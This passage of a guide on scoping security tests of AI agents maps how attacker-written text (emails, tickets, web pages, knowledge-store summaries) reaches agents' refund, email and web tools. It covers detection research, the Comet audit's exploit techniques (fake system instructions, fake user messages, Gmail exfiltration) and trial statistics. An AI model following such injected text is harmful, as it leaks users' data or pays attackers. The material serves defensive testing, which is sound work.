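Invariant Labs released a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan, but published no error rates with it. The design suggests where errors will occur. The graph shows what an agent could do, so it can include sequences that ordinary code blocks. If the drafter's credential covered only the customer who wrote the ticket, the flagged sequence would reveal nothing new to that customer. The scanner may also miss whatever is outside its graph. Snyk admitted after the Jira attack on Cursor that the graph had left out an editor's built-in tools. It would probably also leave out the retailer's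 nightly job, which isn't any agent's tool.

Labels are another likely source of error. A tool that reads code repositories may return public text in one call and private text in the next, so a single label for the tool will sometimes be wrong.

#### Static analysis

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents AgentSecGraph, a static analysis tool that examines agents' code without running it. The tool searches for sensitive operations, such as running commands, writing files, controlling a browser or calling an external tool. It then works backwards through the code to check whether an input that the agent supplies could influence the operation. If the code replaces that input with a fixed value, the tool stops tracing it. The tool also records possible guards, such as a list of permitted commands.

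Cui ran it on 67 public repositories of agent software:

| Finding | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sensitive operations | 23,866 | 100% |
| With evidence of a source that could influence them | 9,821 | 41.15% |
| With evidence of a possible guard | 3,075 | 12.88% |

The run took 51 minutes on a laptop. Reviewing every candidate by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

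In a separate set, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one is awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, guards or limits on use kept the behaviour from qualifying as a vulnerability.

Cui does not present the candidates as vulnerabilities, and does not report how many of the tool's findings are correct or how many real problems it misses. The 41.15% is the share of operations for which the tool found a possible source. The remaining 14,045 may have no such source, or the tool may have missed it because it follows values mainly within local code. The 22 behaviours weren't a random sample of the candidates, so their rate of one in 22 can't be applied to all 23,866 to estimate how many vulnerabilities these projects contain.

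The 22 cases do support the narrower conclusion that an agent's input can reach a powerful operation that is adequately guarded. A team that reported every such flow as a vulnerability would raise false alarms, though these numbers can't show how often.

The tool's coverage is uneven. It found source evidence for 84.14% of operations that write files, but for only 11.28% of calls to external tools and 1.87% of browser actions. An agent's emails, refunds and page requests often go through external tools or a browser, so a lack of source evidence for these sinks is little reason to rule out attacker-writable input.

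#### Flows through a model call

Ordinary static analysis also cannot trace data through the model in an AI application. It can follow a customer's name through code into a prompt, and the model's answer through code into a database, but no code shows how the prompt affected the answer. An analyst can assume that every input to the model affects its output, which causes many false alarms, or that none does, which misses every attack through the model.

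Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, try to fill the gap with a system called PRISM. They collected 8,119 pairs of a prompt field and the resulting output from real applications, and defined 25 labels for what can happen to a field, based on how much of it survives and what form it takes in the output. For example, the model may copy the field, paraphrase it, summarise it, reduce it to a score or ignore it. Four labels, including "ignored" and "policy refusal", mean that the field doesn't reach the output. Just 7% of pairs had only these labels, so assuming that every field reaches the output is usually right about the model call itself.

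Combining the labels with an analysis of the surrounding code brings the bigger gain. The researchers tested 353 pairs, each consisting of a prompt field and a dangerous operation, and human reviewers judged 110 of them to be real flows. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real flows the method finds, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

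| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume everything flows | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| PRISM, best result | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The PRISM rates imply about 39 false alarms and 7 misses, although Xu and colleagues elsewhere report 17 of each without explaining the difference. By either count, PRISM removes most of the 243 false alarms that come from assuming everything flows, but misses some real flows. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who has to fix the findings, but a worse one for a team still mapping its data flows, since a missing path may never get tested.

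Two limits matter for the retailer. A label describes what the model did with one sample value, but an attacker can choose a value that the model is less likely to ignore. Of 30 pairs labelled "ignored", four were real flows. The researchers also didn't evaluate chains of model calls, such as the retailer's summariser feeding its drafter. None of the 11 pairs labelled as general summaries was a real flow, but the retailer's summaries could still be unsafe because the test looked for dangerous operations such as running code, not for stores that another model reads.

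#### Tracking actual runs

Another approach is to record what agents do and trace each action back to its sources. Cai and colleagues built an auditor, NeuroTaint, that examines logs after a run. It records where text entered and keeps that record with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can reconnect an action to text from a session days earlier. When the agent uses a sink, the auditor looks for evidence of influence in several ways:

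1. It checks whether a unique marker that it added to the source appears in the sink's arguments.
2. It looks for long stretches of shared text.
3. It compares meanings using embeddings, both for the whole source and for small pieces of it, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. If it finds nothing, it asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral.

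The last check covers cases where a source changes what the agent does without leaving any of its text in the result. For example, a hostile search result might make an agent send its notes to a different address. The check relies on a model to predict what the agent would have done, so it can be wrong.

The researchers tested the auditor on 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sink. They compared it with FIDES, the information-flow system from Costa and colleagues:

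| System | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| FIDES | 106 | 92 | 0.505 | 0.540 |

Ten of NeuroTaint's misses involved text changed by repeated paraphrasing or storage. Most of its false alarms came from output on the same topic as an untrusted source, or facts the model could have known anyway. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its creators designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it detects, whereas FIDES is meant to block flows during a run. On two existing sets of agent attacks, the systems scored almost the same.

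Real traffic also contains a different mix of cases. NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 8% of the scenarios without a flow. If only one run in 100 contained a flow and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. At a help desk, by contrast, customers' words legitimately appear in most replies, so most alarms would probably be correct but harmless, and someone would have to decide which ones matter.

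Measured recall fell to 0.547 when the agent in the scenarios ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Stronger models sometimes refused before they reached the sink, and those scenarios counted as misses even though there was no flow to find. The lower recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor worked less well.

A simpler design tracks each session as a whole. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools. An administrator or developer labels each tool by whether it reads and writes confidential data. In a case study of the GitHub attack, the gateway marked the session as public once the agent had read public issues, then blocked the agent from reading a private repository. Ntousakis acknowledges that the labels are limited because they are manual and have only two levels. At the retailer, the same policy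 could stop the drafter from doing its job, which requires looking up an order after reading a customer's ticket.

Logs from either system record only what has happened. If no employee has asked the research assistant about lamp shades since the hostile summary arrived, the logs won't show that path.

### Combining the methods by hand

The methods make different mistakes, so they can check each other:

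| Method | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source/sink matrix | Paths that a guard blocks | Inputs, sinks and scheduled jobs that nobody listed |
| Replacement test | Powers that an outsider could only partly control | Effects beyond the first sink, if the team stops there |
| Lethal trifecta | Agents with strict limits in code | Harm without data theft; chains of agents |
| Rule of Two | Agents with strict limits in code | Harm from two properties; properties spread over several sessions |
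| Toxic flow analysis | Tool sequences that can't happen in practice | Unlisted tools and jobs; tools with the wrong label |
| Static analysis | Operations with effective guards | Flows through external tools, browsers and stores |
| Run-time tracking | Output that only resembles a source | Paths that no recorded run has used |

The team can use the matrix as its main list and add what it finds with the other methods. It applies the replacement test to each model to fill in the cells, then follows every write to a store into the next application. The trifecta and the Rule of Two help the team decide which agents to examine first, but passing either test doesn't remove a path. If a scanner finds a tool or operation that isn't in the matrix, the team adds a row. If static analysis finds a guard, someone reads the code to see what the guard stops. When a flow appears in a log, the team raises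 the evidence grade of the arrows that the flow used.

The result is a short record for each path. Three of the retailer's might look like this:

| Path | Worst result | Current guard | Methods likely to find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email → ticket → drafter → refund | An undeserved refund | $100 limit | All except the trifecta | Documented |
| Email → ticket → summary → knowledge store → drafter → refund | Undeserved refunds on many tickets | $100 limit on each | Matrix; replacement test, if the team follows the summary | Assumed |
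| Web page → research assistant → page request | Company data leaves | None | All three quick tests; toxic flow analysis | Documented |

The path through the summary should be ranked by the possible loss and by how easily an outsider can start it, which here takes one email. It has the weakest evidence and the fewest methods likely to find it, so a team that ranked paths by how many tools reported them would put it last. But the tools would probably miss it because they don't examine the nightly job, so a lack of reports doesn't indicate whether an attacker could use the path.

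## Turning the map into an engagement scope

An engagement scope is the agreed list of systems, attacker positions, data paths and limits for a security test. To write one, the team turns each path on the map into a test, ranks the tests, and decides how many fit in the available time.

### From a path to a test

A path such as "email to ticket to summary to refund" leaves a lot open. One tester might start from a new outside address and another from an administrator's account, and their results would mean different things. A test definition settles five points in advance. For the invented retailer's path through the knowledge store, they might be:

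| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Starting position | Anyone with an email address: a new outside account that has never bought anything |
| Entry field | The body of an email to the support address |
| Route | Mailbox → help desk → closed ticket → summary → nightly job → knowledge store → reply drafter |
| Sink | The drafter's refund tool |
| Condition for success | The test payment system records a refund that the retailer's written policy forbids, on a later ticket from a different test customer |

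The starting position and entry field keep testers from taking shortcuts, such as pasting text straight into the prompt, which would skip the spam filter and the search. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit software security foundation, recommends adding text through the access an attacker would realistically have, such as a ticket comment or a wiki edit, and letting the real pipeline process it.

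The success condition should be something a person can check outside the model, because the model's output may describe a refund that was never made or omit one that was. OWASP advises pairing each attack with its own detection method, and considers checks on downstream systems more effective than scanning the model's output. To test for leaks, the team can create a fake order with a unique number and count an attempt as successful if that number arrives at the tester's server.

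Testers should also record how far each failed attempt got. If the drafter called the refund tool and hit the $100 limit, only the limit prevented a larger loss, and someone could raise it later.

The tester runs two checks before any attack. The first confirms that the controls work in ordinary use. If the $100 limit never worked, a tester who saw a $400 refund during an attack would wrongly conclude that the attack had broken it. For the second, the tester bypasses the model and sends a refund request directly to the payment system with the drafter's credential. If the system refunds an order that doesn't belong to the person who wrote the ticket, only the model's behavior protects that sink. The second check takes minutes and usually needs only one trial, because ordinary code returns the same result each time.

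### Ranking the paths

The team ranks paths by harm, the access an attacker needs, the actions that staff have to take, and the evidence grade.

For harm, OWASP suggests asking how much an agent does without approval, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A false refund policy in the knowledge store rates as harmful on all four counts. The writer classes determine access, which needs only three bands: strangers, people with an account that the company grants, and staff or someone who has stolen a staff account. Staff actions include closing a ticket or asking the assistant a question. Most will happen anyway, but each is another point at which an attack can fail.

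A weak evidence grade is a reason to run a marker test early, because an "assumed" path may not exist but may also be as dangerous as it looks. When paths tie in priority, the team can test the one with the weaker grade first.

The team sorts the paths by harm, then access, then staff actions, then evidence. It can move a path up or down if it records the reason.

Many risk registers instead score each criterion and multiply the scores. Suppose a team scores harm and ease of access from 1 to 3. A severe leak that requires a stolen password gets 3 × 1 = 3, and a moderate loss that requires a customer account gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the moderate loss ranks first. But the scores only put the levels in order. If the team had labelled the harm levels 1, 3 and 10, which may be closer to the losses in money, the leak would score 10 and the moderate loss 6, so the ranking would reverse even though neither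 path had changed.

Multiplying by an evidence score is worse. If "assumed" counts as 1 and "observed" as 3, a path ranks lower just because nobody has examined it.

Multiplication makes sense when the team has actual probabilities and losses, because the product is then an expected loss, but teams rarely have those before a test. The weakness of sorting is that a small difference in harm can outweigh a large difference in access. However, a reviewer can see which criterion determined a path's rank and object to it, which is much harder with a single score such as 12.

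### The retailer's ranked list

This list is invented, like the retailer. It contains the outsiders' paths from the source/sink matrix, plus one that starts with a stolen account.

| Rank | Path | Harm | Access | Staff actions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket → drafter → email containing other customers' orders | High | Strangers | None | Documented |
| 2 | Ticket → drafter → undeserved refund | Medium | Strangers | None | Documented |
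| 3 | Ticket → summary → knowledge store → drafter → refunds on many tickets | High | Strangers | Close the ticket | Assumed |
| 4 | Ticket → summary → knowledge store → drafter → hostile link to many customers | High | Strangers | Close the ticket | Assumed |
| 5 | Web page → research assistant → company data in a page request | High | Strangers | Ask a question | Documented |
| 6 | Ticket → summary → knowledge store → research assistant → company data in a page request | High | Strangers | Close the ticket; ask a question | Assumed |
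| 7 | Policy document → knowledge store → drafter → refunds on many tickets | High | Stolen editor's account | None | Documented |
| 8 | Web page → research assistant → false answer | Low | Strangers | Ask a question | Documented |
| 9 | Ticket → summary → knowledge store → research assistant → false answer | Low | Strangers | Close the ticket; ask a question | Assumed |

Sorting alone would put the single undeserved refund seventh, below a path that requires a stolen password. The team moved it to second because an attacker can repeat it from new addresses, so the total loss could far exceed $100. It also shares most of its route with the first path, so testing it takes little extra work.

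### The Comet audit

*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which Trail of Bits published in February 2026, describes a test guided by a data-flow map. Before launching its AI browser Comet, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the browser's assistant. The work took place in April 2025.

The auditors first drew two main trust zones, the user's computer, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. They then examined the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching browser history, because each tool moves data between the zones. They found that an attacker might use these tools to take private data from sites where the user was logged in.

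```
attacker's page --> assistant's context window <-- Gmail, through the user's login
                               |
                               v
                 request to an outside address --> attacker's server
```

The five exploits Trail of Bits built all fit a five-part test definition. The starting position was that of anyone who could publish a web page, and the entry field was the page's text. The route began when a user asked for a summary of the page and continued through the assistant's tools to the user's Gmail account. The sink was a request to an outside address, and the test succeeded when the user's emails reached the attacker's server.

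The exploits combined four techniques: false instructions on how to summarise the page, fake security checks, fake system instructions and fake messages from the user. In several, a link to the attacker's site redirected to Gmail, so the assistant collected private email while it seemed to be gathering parts of a page.

The auditors accidentally included spelling mistakes in a fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant treated the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concludes that the exploit needed the mistakes, but doesn't report how many times it ran each version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

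The audit shows that these paths existed in the version of Comet that Trail of Bits tested. It can't show that the map led the auditors to anything they would otherwise have missed, because nobody tested the same browser without a map. The account doesn't give success rates or list failed attacks. Trail of Bits sells such audits and Perplexity paid for this one, so neither had much reason to publish a disappointing result.

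Perplexity's security lead says the work helped close the gaps before launch. But in July 2025, Brave reported the Reddit comment attack on Comet, which also began with a page summary and read the user's Gmail. The fixes for the audited exploits may have worked as intended, since the attacks differ in detail, but outside text could still reach the same data.

### How many trials to run

A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so each test of a model's behaviour needs repeated trials. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.08, which was also the rate at which small models followed hidden web instructions in plain text. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

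1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81

A team that runs 20 trials therefore has a 19% chance of missing this weakness. It needs 36 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

If a team runs 60 trials and none succeeds, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, here 5%. For some paths, this bound isn't very reassuring. If the rate were 4.9%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. OWASP also warns against dismissing rare but severe outcomes only because testers seldom saw them.

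The bound covers the whole route, so it can obscure how little the team has learned about the model. If the planted text reached the drafter in only 12 of the 60 trials, the drafter had only 12 chances to follow it and did not, and the upper bound on how often it would follow the text is about 22%. The retailer would then be relying on the search to keep leaving the text out.

Control trials help too, because models make mistakes even without an attacker. If the drafter pays undeserved refunds on 3 of 60 honest tickets, 4 undeserved refunds in 60 attack trials are poor evidence that the attack worked. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (OWASP, 2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds that separate a model's normal variation from a security problem.

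#### Adaptive attackers and model updates

Both calculations assume a fixed success rate and independent trials. Attackers can change their wording after each failure, so their success rate may rise, and 60 trials of one email are weak evidence about the next version. If the Comet auditors had tested only the correctly spelled warning and it had failed 60 times, they could have reported a success rate below 5% while the misspelled version still worked.

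The team can learn more from its trials by varying the text, for example by trying 20 wordings three times each. But if the three trials of each wording nearly always agree, the team has learned little more than it would from 20 trials, for which the upper bound is about 14%. OWASP also advises testing long conversations separately, since an attack that fails in a single message may succeed over several.

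A model update also weakens the figures, because the trials measured the old model. The new model could be more or less resistant, and the 60 earlier failures set no bound on its rate. The same is true after a change to the system prompt or the tools. The team should run its trials on the production configuration and record the exact model version with each result.

### Limits on the test

Security tests of AI applications can harm people outside the test, because planted text stays in a data store until someone removes it, and the model may use it when answering a real customer. The scope should therefore state where testers may plant text, what effects the text is allowed to have, and how testers will remove it.

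#### Test accounts and a test copy

*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, which summarizes guidance from an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, includes isolated test environments among the preparations. An isolated copy prevents most accidents, but it may lack the live system's spam filter, old documents and scheduled jobs. The team can therefore send harmless markers through the live system to see what arrives, and run attacks only in a copy with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions. In the copy, the payment system uses test money and outgoing email goes to a mailbox the testers control.

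The testers need at least two customer accounts, because many harmful results involve one customer's text affecting another customer. They also need accounts like those of the employees who would close a ticket or ask the assistant a question. The starting position still applies, so a tester acting as a stranger can't use what they learned from an employee's account.

#### Planted content

A register of planted content lists each item's unique number, location, author, date and planned removal date. Each item should affect only test records. For example, a false refund policy can apply to a single invented lamp. If the policy ends up in the live store, the drafter is unlikely to apply it to a real customer's order.

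Testers shouldn't post hostile text on Reddit or other public sites. The sites' owners haven't agreed to the test, and other companies' assistants could read the text. Testers can instead alter search results inside their own test environment, or serve the text from their own website only to the test copy of the application.

The testers remove planted content and check that it is gone in the same way as for markers. OWASP makes this check a separate test of whether deleting a document from its source also removes it from the index and the retrieval cache. A failure is worth reporting because the company would have the same trouble removing a real attacker's text.

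#### Other companies' systems

The retailer can authorise testing of its own settings, accounts and data in a hosted help desk, but not attacks on the provider's servers or on other customers. devansh's practitioner's guide, *AI pentest scoping playbook*, recommends listing providers that the client doesn't control as out of scope and requiring written authorisation with names, signatures and dates.

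A scope that excludes a provider's systems should still include some of the paths that pass through them. For example, an email may reach the retailer's drafter through a hosted help desk, and the retailer can test both ends with its own accounts. If a path depends on something inside the provider, such as a store that several customers share, the report lists it as untested unless the provider agrees to the test.

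#### Customer data

OWASP advises against using real user data in tests without consent and anonymisation. But replacing every document with an invented one distorts the test, because planted text is more likely to appear in search results when the store has few good passages on the subject. The retailer can copy its real policy documents, which contain no personal data, and replace customers' tickets with a similar number of invented ones of similar length and topic.

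Testers need only a fake record to show that data can leave the system. If an attack exposes a real record, they should note which field appeared without copying its contents.

#### When to stop

The testers pause and call a named contact if:

- real customer data appears in any output;
- planted text reaches a real customer, or an employee who isn't part of the test;
- a real payment, deletion or outgoing message occurs;
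- an agent contacts a system that isn't on the agreed list;
- the testers can't find an item in the register;
- they see signs of an actual attacker.

The contact needs a way to switch off the agent and its scheduled jobs. Revoking the tester's account wouldn't be enough, because the nightly job would still copy text already in the help desk.

### Time away from the map

A map can narrow testers' attention. If the team spends every day on listed paths, it will find problems there and may conclude that the list was complete. devansh makes a related complaint about scope documents in general, which is that attackers will test the things testers skip because the scope omits them.

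One remedy is to reserve two days of the engagement for a tester who hasn't seen the map. This tester gets the same accounts and limits as the others and tries to cause any of the harms on the ranked list by any permitted route. Afterwards, the team compares the results with the map. If this tester finds serious paths as quickly as the testers who use the map, the inventory probably has large gaps, and the next engagement should spend more time on mapping. If this tester finds only listed paths, that is only mild support for the map, because two days is a short time to search.

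How much time to reserve is a matter of judgement, because there appears to be no published comparison of engagements with and without a map. A fair comparison would give teams of similar skill the same application, with vulnerabilities planted in advance, and the same number of days, including any spent on mapping. It would need several teams on each side, since skill varies a lot between testers. For now, the case for a map depends on examples such as Comet and on the argument that testers can't deliberately test a route they don't know about.

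### A ten-day plan

This plan, also invented, assumes the retailer's map is finished and two testers are available. A third tester, who hasn't seen the map, joins for two days.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Check permissions, accounts and contacts. Send ordinary tickets through the test copy. Send markers to the live support address. |
| 2 | Call the order and payment systems directly with the drafter's credential. Trace the markers and update the evidence grades. |
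| 3 | Test direct tickets to the drafter (paths 1 and 2). |
| 4–5 | Test summaries that reach the drafter (paths 3 and 4). |
| 6 | Test both routes to the research assistant's page requests (paths 5 and 6). |
| 7–8 | The third tester explores without the map. The other two repeat unclear results. |
| 9 | Follow up on the exploration, then test the stolen editor's account (path 7). |
| 10 | Remove planted content, check that it has gone, and go through the results with the retailer. |

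The scope sets aside no separate time for testing the two paths that lead to false answers. The testers note any false answers they see on day 6, and the report lists the rest of the testing on those paths as not done.

The second day's results can change the plan. If the markers don't reach the knowledge store, and a developer shows from the code that the nightly job copies only ticket categories, the testers can rule out the four paths through summaries. They then have two or three days for the stolen account and the false answers.

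Running 60 trials of a path through a summary would be impractical if each had to wait for the nightly job. In the test copy, the testers can start the job themselves, so 60 trials at three minutes each take three hours. They can also reset the knowledge store after every trial, since text planted in one trial could affect later ones.

### Guidance from OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance both publish guidance for this kind of test, and they organise it differently.

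OWASP's 2025 guide puts applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions first, so a customer-facing agent would come before a simple text classifier. For models deeply built into business processes, the guide suggests giving testers some inside knowledge or having them start from a system assumed to be already compromised. It also covers bias and misinformation, which a map of attacker-writable inputs mostly doesn't address.

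OWASP's *AI security testing* is closer to the method described here. Before testing an agent, the team lists its tools, data sources, trust boundaries and external inputs, and agrees on minimum coverage. OWASP counts an untested route into the document store as a finding.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives practical steps for testing agents against 12 categories of threat, including knowledge base poisoning, control hijacking and multi-agent exploitation. Its four phases are preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. According to Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025), preparation includes mapping the agent's permissions and choosing the data sources to target. The Cloud Security Alliance guide leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO, the organisation's separate framework.

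A category list helps a team notice subjects it forgot, but it can split one attack path across separate tests. The retailer's false refund policy involves knowledge base poisoning, two models and a harmful tool call. A team that tested each category separately might poison the knowledge base in one test and attack the refund tool in another, and miss that one email can do both. Writing the category numbers beside each mapped path keeps the path together and shows which categories have no path.

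In July 2026, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's new *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, described the manual's eight phases. Planning and scoping come first, and mapping data flows and trust boundaries comes third. This order suits the way companies buy tests, since the contract needs a price and a list of systems, but it makes the first scope depend on what the client already knows. For example, Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) lists six scoping questions on topics such as model hosting, training and goals, but none about who can write to the model's inputs.

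A contract can handle this by setting a provisional scope and a fixed date for both sides to revise it using the map. Or the client can buy the mapping separately and agree on the test afterwards. The second arrangement makes the price of the test easier to estimate, but it takes longer, and the system may change between the mapping and the test.

### Changes that need a new map

Some changes alter the paths, while others only alter how often an attack along them succeeds:

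| Change | Update the map? | Repeat the trials? |
|---|---|---|
| New connector, import job or memory feature | Yes | On affected paths |
| New tool, wider permissions or a different credential | Yes | On affected paths |
| New writers, such as open registration or a shared folder | Yes | If the new writers control different fields |
| Output that the application now saves where a model can read it | Yes | On affected paths |
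| New parser, filter or search settings | Check the affected arrows | Yes |
| New approval rule or spending limit | Note the guard | On paths to that sink |
| New model version or system prompt | Only if it adds inputs or tools | Yes |

Many of these changes happen without anyone telling the security team. An administrator can switch on a connector in minutes, and an outside supplier can rewrite a tool's description. The company can export its connectors, tool definitions and permission groups every week and have a script report differences from the mapped version. It can also add a question to its change request form about whether the change lets a model read or write anything new.

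Successful attacks are worth keeping as automatic tests that run before each release. According to NeuralTrust, the new OWASP manual includes this practice. These tests show whether an old attack works again, but they can't detect a new path, so they don't replace comparing settings.

Even if nothing on the list seems to have changed, the team should review the map on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, because the weekly comparison covers only the systems the team already knows about.

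### The final report

The report should let a reader see what the testers tried on each path and repeat it. For the path through summaries to refunds, an invented result might read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting position | New outside email account |
| Configuration | Model version, system prompt version and settings on the dates of the test |
| Trials | 60, using 20 wordings |
| Text reached the knowledge store | 41 |
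| Text reached the drafter | 33 |
| Drafter called the refund tool wrongly | 5 |
| Payment system made the refund | 5 |
| Control trials with a wrong refund | 0 of 60 |
| Evidence grade | Observed, previously assumed |

These counts suggest where to fix the problem. The payment system made every wrong refund that the drafter requested, and an ownership check wouldn't help if each customer asked for a refund on their own order. The retailer could have the payment system check each refund against the written policy, or stop copying free-text summaries into the data store. A new model might lower the count of five, but the other two changes would still protect the retailer if a later model were worse.

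The report should also contain the dated map, the ranked list with reasons for any changes in rank, and the results of the exploration. It should list untested paths with the reason for each, such as lack of time or a provider's refusal. It should also include the register of planted content, with the date someone confirmed each removal and any copies left in backups. The exact attack text belongs in a separate file with restricted access, because employees may store the report where an AI assistant can read it.

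Each finding needs an owner and a retest date. The retest should repeat the original trials and the control trials, since a fix that makes the drafter refuse every refund would also produce no successful attacks.
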